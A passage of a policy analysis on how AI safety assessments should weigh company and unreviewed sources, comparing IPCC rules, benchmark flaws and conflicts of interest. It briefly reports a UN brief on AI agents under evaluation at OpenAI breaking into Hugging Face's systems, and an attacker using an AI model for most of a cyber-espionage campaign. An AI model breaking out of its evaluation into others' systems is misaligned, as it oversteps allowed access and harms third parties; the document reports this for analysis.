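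The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because they were the most likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. If a model could never pass those 82 honestly, its highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above Claude Opus 4.6's score. This ceiling is rough, because a faulty test may still accept some correct fixes. But it suggests that differences between the best models had come to depend more on luck or memorised answers than on skill.

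OpenAI took about 18 months to find these faults in a benchmark it had described as verified. The admission was somewhat against its interest, because it had used the scores to promote its models, but it did not hurt OpenAI much, because rival models were by then doing about as well on the benchmark. OpenAI had also put the problems and their tests online, so outsiders could check the claim. In September 2026 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

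An assessment that cited a SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 would have misstated what the score measured, whether the number came from a system card or a university paper. Coding the source by authorship and peer-review status would not have warned readers. The benchmark's faults came to light because someone paid people with enough time and expertise to examine the individual problems.

### What each kind of source can support

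Among the checks in the last column, looking up whether a conference has accepted a preprint takes minutes, while repeating an experiment can take months.

| Kind of source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | What would raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Which tests a developer says it ran on a model, and the results it published | That it published every important result, or that the model is safe | A full list of the tests it ran, and outsiders who repeat some of them on the released model |
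| Company web page | That a product exists and what its maker claims for it | How well the product works | A saved, dated copy and a second source with its own data |
| Company report on users or misuse | That the company saw a certain kind of use on its own service | How common that use is overall, or that the company saw all of it | An outside auditor with access to the logs, or matching evidence from victims or other companies |
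| Company technical report or preprint | How the company says it built or tested a system | That the results hold when others run the tests | Public code or a downloadable model, and an independent repeat |
| University preprint | What the authors found with the models they tested | That other experts accept the method, or that newer models behave the same way | Later acceptance by a journal or conference, and a new test on a current model |
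| Peer-reviewed paper | That at least one set of reviewers thought the work good enough to publish | That it has no errors, or that it describes current systems | An independent repeat, and a clear statement of the model version and test date |
| Outside evaluation with special access | Results that the developer did not produce itself | What the evaluator could not see or was not free to publish | Disclosure of access, funding and any right of the developer to approve the text |
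| Benchmark score from any source | How many of the test's problems a model passed under the stated conditions | That the problems are sound, or that the model had not seen the answers | An audit of individual problems, and new problems written after the model's training |

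## Rules that assessment bodies apply to such sources

An assessment body can handle an unreviewed or company source in five main ways: leave it out, cite it with a visible mark, state how much confidence each claim deserves, ask for independent support, or keep a copy and have outsiders review it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long faced these choices, and it tightened its rules after publishing a wrong date that came from a magazine article.

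### The glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if warming continued at the current rate. The volume cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. That article reported comments by an Indian glaciologist, and no peer-reviewed study supported the date. Some glaciologists suspect that the date came from a misreading of a 1996 report for UNESCO, which projected a large loss of ice from glaciers outside the polar regions by 2350.

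The next sentence in the IPCC volume gave the glaciers' area as 500,000 square kilometres, many times the true figure, so a specialist could have seen that something was wrong. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, queried the passage in draft, but the authors kept the date. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The date appeared only in a regional chapter, not in the summary for policymakers.

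Another weak source did reach the summary, where the IPCC told governments, with high confidence, that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The source was a short policy paper that no journal had reviewed. In the same volume, the IPCC wrote that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the correct figure is 26%. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong number, so official sources need checking too.

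In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. That August, the council's committee reported that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that authors did not always follow the rules on unreviewed literature. It asked for clearer guidance on how to judge such sources, a list of unacceptable kinds, and a visible mark on unreviewed sources in the reports.

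Under the IPCC's current procedure, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but must check the quality of each one. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and authors may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts. If a source is not publicly available, authors must send a copy to the IPCC's staff, who make it available to reviewers on request. The IPCC did not adopt a visible mark for unreviewed sources, which appear in the same reference lists as journal articles.

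These rules would not necessarily have stopped the glacier error. The authors had cited a WWF report, which a chapter team could still use today, and that report relied on the magazine article. Someone had to open the WWF report and follow its reference to catch the mistake.

### The IPCC's confidence terms

The IPCC also revised how its authors express confidence. Under guidance from 2010, they rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The two scales measure different things, so an author can have very high confidence that an event is unlikely.

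According to the guidance, evidence is generally most robust when it comes from several consistent and independent lines of work. This would be a useful test for AI assessments. Under it, the published doubling times for AI agents' tasks count as one line of evidence because they all use METR's data.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles review

Bengio and colleagues had outsiders review the 2026 edition in two rounds. Specialists read early drafts, and the writers then sent a consolidated draft to the advisory panel of government nominees, a group of 24 senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate". They had full discretion over the content, so a company could not remove a sentence it objected to.

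The acknowledgements list 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Not all of them develop large models; Deloitte, for example, is a consultancy. By a hand count, there are also 30 civil-society reviewers. One of these, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry, and five others, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had staff on the writing team.

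Neither xAI nor any Chinese company is on the industry list. The 2026 edition cites documents by DeepSeek and Alibaba, but unlike developers on the list, they apparently had no chance to correct what the writers said about their models. It is unclear whether the missing companies declined or were never asked.

Company reviewers can catch mistakes, such as a wrong release date or a test result attributed to the wrong version of a model. But a company has much more reason to correct errors that make it look bad than errors that flatter it, and it need not mention unfavorable results that it may know are missing. Publishing the comments would let outsiders see what each company asked for. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' responses, but the comments on the AI report do not seem to be public.

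The review process also does not settle which sources the writers should use. The series published indicators of a high-quality source in 2024, but they leave so much to judgement that they work more as advice than as a test. The account of the process at the start of the 2026 edition describes the reviewers in some detail but does not explain how the writers chose what to cite.

The assessment marks company evidence more carefully in its reference list than in its sentences. Of the seven items in the list of main developments, only the one on cyberattacks attributes its evidence to AI companies. The item on biological weapons mentions "pre-deployment testing" but omits that the companies tested their own models. In the chapters, an asterisk beside the reference number marks company evidence, but the executive summary, which ministers are most likely to read, has no such marker.

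### The UN panel's rules on evidence

The General Assembly resolution that founded the UN panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for assessments that synthesise existing research and follow principles such as independence, scientific credibility and rigour. It does not specify which sources the panel may use or how it should treat unreviewed ones.

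This was partly a political choice. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The IPCC's member governments decide its rules of procedure, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out their own.

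The panel had little time before its first report. It first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations report mentions no outside reviewers in its description of this process, and says that wider consultation with external experts will follow. It presents the findings as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but readers cannot tell which findings members disagreed about.

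The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports, and Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. The first appeared on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version" and covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. This simple form of grading suits a document written within weeks of the events, but it does not show how well the evidence supports each statement about the incident itself.

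### Conflicts of interest and donors

The resolution requires candidates for the UN panel to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The United Nations' *FAQ* presents this as the main safeguard of impartiality, and says that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. But the resolution does not say that members' disclosures must be public, and Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the report included no disclosures.

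The resolution also limits the panel to two members with the same affiliation. This stops any one company from dominating the panel but does little to limit industry's overall share, since 20 companies could fill all 40 seats. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, identifies two of them as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Governments can also raise concerns about members' interests. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine pointed to a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

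The European Union has a stricter standard for its own panel of AI experts, who should be independent from any provider of AI systems or models (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

A complete ban on AI company employees would deprive the UN panel of some people who know how developers test their models. The panel could keep these members but bar them from working on passages about their employer, including choosing the sources for those passages, though the resolution does not require this.

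It is also hard to show the public that panel members serve "in a personal capacity". *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Barral as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and describes her as both a Google DeepMind executive and a member of the panel. A reader can't tell from the quotation whether she was speaking for her employer. There is no particular reason to think she was, since Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, made a similar point at the same event.

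The panel's secretariat thanks four donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The resolution also invites private-sector contributions, as long as they are public, so an AI company could donate within the rules.

On 25 September 2026 the British news site Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company, and its existence does not show that it affected anyone's choice of sources. To test whether it did, outsiders would need the members' declarations and a record of who drafted each passage.

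The InterAcademy Partnership, which has since absorbed the council that reviewed the IPCC, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent. If the UN panel published the declarations, such allegations would be easier to confirm or dismiss.

Bengio is involved in both AI assessments, as are two of his senior advisers for the 2026 edition, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel. This overlap is not a financial conflict, and experts in a small field often serve on several bodies. But when the two reports agree, governments should not treat them as independent judgements, especially when the UN panel cites the 2026 edition as its source.

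### What AI assessments can copy from the IPCC

AI safety assessments could easily adopt the IPCC's confidence terms, because the terms do not depend on the subject. They could just as easily adopt its practice of publishing review comments and its requirement to keep copies of sources that are hard to obtain. The IPCC's glacier error is a good reason to trace each main claim back to the original data, whatever kind of document the writers cite.

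Other parts of the IPCC's process would be hard to apply to AI. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would appear in late 2028 or 2029. The scale of review would also be hard to match. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with about 78,000 comments, while the 2026 AI report had just over 30 writers.

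The ban on blogs would remove useful independent evidence, such as the updates on METR's website. The rule of giving priority to peer-reviewed literature "if available" would usually have no effect on claims about the newest models, because no peer-reviewed study exists yet.

Climate and AI assessments differ most in who holds the data. Public agencies collect many of the main temperature records, and research groups in different countries can analyse them, so an oil company could not hide the warming of the atmosphere by refusing to cooperate. An AI developer can withhold test results and customer records that nobody else has. The IPCC's rules help authors choose between available sources, but they can't make a company release one.

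### Judging the five options

A narrow exclusion makes more sense than leaving out all unreviewed sources, which would be the simplest rule to apply but would leave the 2026 edition with far too little evidence. Writers could refuse to cite a figure for a product's accuracy unless its maker has published the method, and they could refuse a second-hand account when the original is available. These rules would probably have required the UN panel to drop its figure of 93% for a healthcare assistant, which it took from a trade magazine.

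Marking sources takes little effort and leaves the decision to the reader, but a mark such as the asterisk does not show what is wrong with a source or how much that matters for the claim. Attribution in the sentence works better. In "OpenAI reports that 700 million people use ChatGPT each week", the attribution adds only three words and can remain when someone copies the sentence into a briefing. A sensible rule would require attribution for every key claim whose data come only from a developer, in the summary as well as in the chapters.

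Grading takes more work because the writers have to agree on a judgement for each claim. The table below applies the IPCC's terms to four claims about AI. The grades are illustrative, and other assessors might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text can persuade as well as human writing in experiments | Robust: several academic studies | High | High |
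| Attackers use AI tools in cyber operations | Medium: reports from several companies and some malware that outsiders can examine | High | High |
| An attacker used AI to automate 80–90% of an intrusion | Limited: one company's records | No second source | Low |
| Models from mid-2025 substantially help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons | Medium: one randomised trial and some smaller studies, one by a developer | Low | Low |

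The second and third claims have similar sources but very different grades, and an asterisk cannot show that difference. But a grade is only useful if someone has first traced the claim to its source. The IPCC gave its claim about African harvests a label of high confidence, which probably made the weak source behind it harder to notice.

Requiring independent support would best protect against exaggeration by companies. But outsiders can't provide it for some facts, such as a company's reasons for adding a safeguard, and an assessment that left these out would be less informative. A body would also have to define "independent". flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a security blog post, objects to the UN panel's use of the Mozilla engineers' article on Claude Mythos Preview because Mozilla took part in Anthropic's Glasswing project. The post calls the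 panel's references an "entirely closed circle". That seems too harsh, since Mozilla had its own reason to check the flaws. The objection would be fairer if the panel had used the article to show that Mythos was better than other models, a claim Mozilla had less need to check.

If a company gains when readers believe its claim, assessment writers should look for independent support. If they find none, they should attribute the claim to the company and lower its grade. This would be better than requiring independent support only for reassuring claims. That rule would address the risk that a government may fail to act because it wrongly believes a model is safe, but it would make assessments too alarming and let through exaggerated claims about dangerous capabilities, which can serve as advertising.

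The fifth option, keeping a copy and arranging a review, is the most demanding, although keeping the copy takes almost no effort. The review could work much like a journal's, with two or three outside experts reading a system card and sending the developer questions, such as which tests it ran but did not report.

An assessment body could not do this for every company document it cites, but it could for the few that support its main claims. If three reviewers each spent two days on each of a dozen documents, the work would take 72 person-days. Bengio's team might have some leverage, because several developers already review its drafts and it could ask them to answer questions about their own documents in return. A developer could still refuse or answer incompletely, but the assessment could then report that.

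### When strict standards delay action

Stricter standards can also do harm. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. They compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries demanded more proof to delay regulation. Casper was also in the writing group of the 2026 AI report.

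"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce more evidence. It lists 15 policy goals that would help, including independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Their warning is especially relevant where companies control the data. If an assessment included a risk only after independent researchers had confirmed it, a developer could keep the risk out by refusing access to its model or records, and the most secretive companies would benefit most.

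Weak standards can also serve industry. A developer that exaggerates what its models can do may attract investors and customers, and an assessment that repeats the claim gives it authority. Governments may then spend money on the wrong risk. An error can also damage trust in an assessment's other findings, as happened in 2010, when critics used a single wrong date to attack an IPCC report of several thousand pages.

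An assessment can reduce the conflict by applying stricter standards to how it describes evidence than to what evidence it includes. It can report a serious risk with low confidence, and a government can still decide that the possible harm justifies a precaution. Governments often act on uncertain evidence in other areas, such as pandemics and national security. Casper and his co-authors could reply that opponents of regulation will quote only the words "low confidence". That is a danger, but hiding the weakness of the evidence would give opponents a better argument once they discovered it.

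### A model source note

A short source note for each key claim would put most of these rules into practice. The example below covers the claim about an automated intrusion, which comes from a page on Anthropic's website. The United Nations report also lists that page in its references.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 2025 an attacker used an AI model to do 80–90% of the work in a cyber-espionage campaign |
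| Source | Anthropic, "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", web page, November 2025 |
| Author | Company: Anthropic developed the model that the attacker used |
| Review status | Unreviewed |
| Origin of data | Self-reported, from activity on Anthropic's own service |
| Independent support | For the percentage, none known. For the wider claim that attackers use AI, reports from other companies and malware that outsiders can examine |
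| Company's interest | Mixed: the misuse is embarrassing, but the report also advertises the model's abilities and Anthropic's monitoring |
| Confidence | High that attackers use AI tools, low for the percentage |
| Saved copy | Needed, with the date, because Anthropic corrected the page after publication |

Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second during the attack, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An assessment that copied the first wording would have greatly overstated the speed, and without a saved copy of the original, its readers could not have seen where the error came from.

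The full note could go in an appendix or online. The summary would need only one sentence: "Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its model for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, but outsiders have not been able to check that figure."
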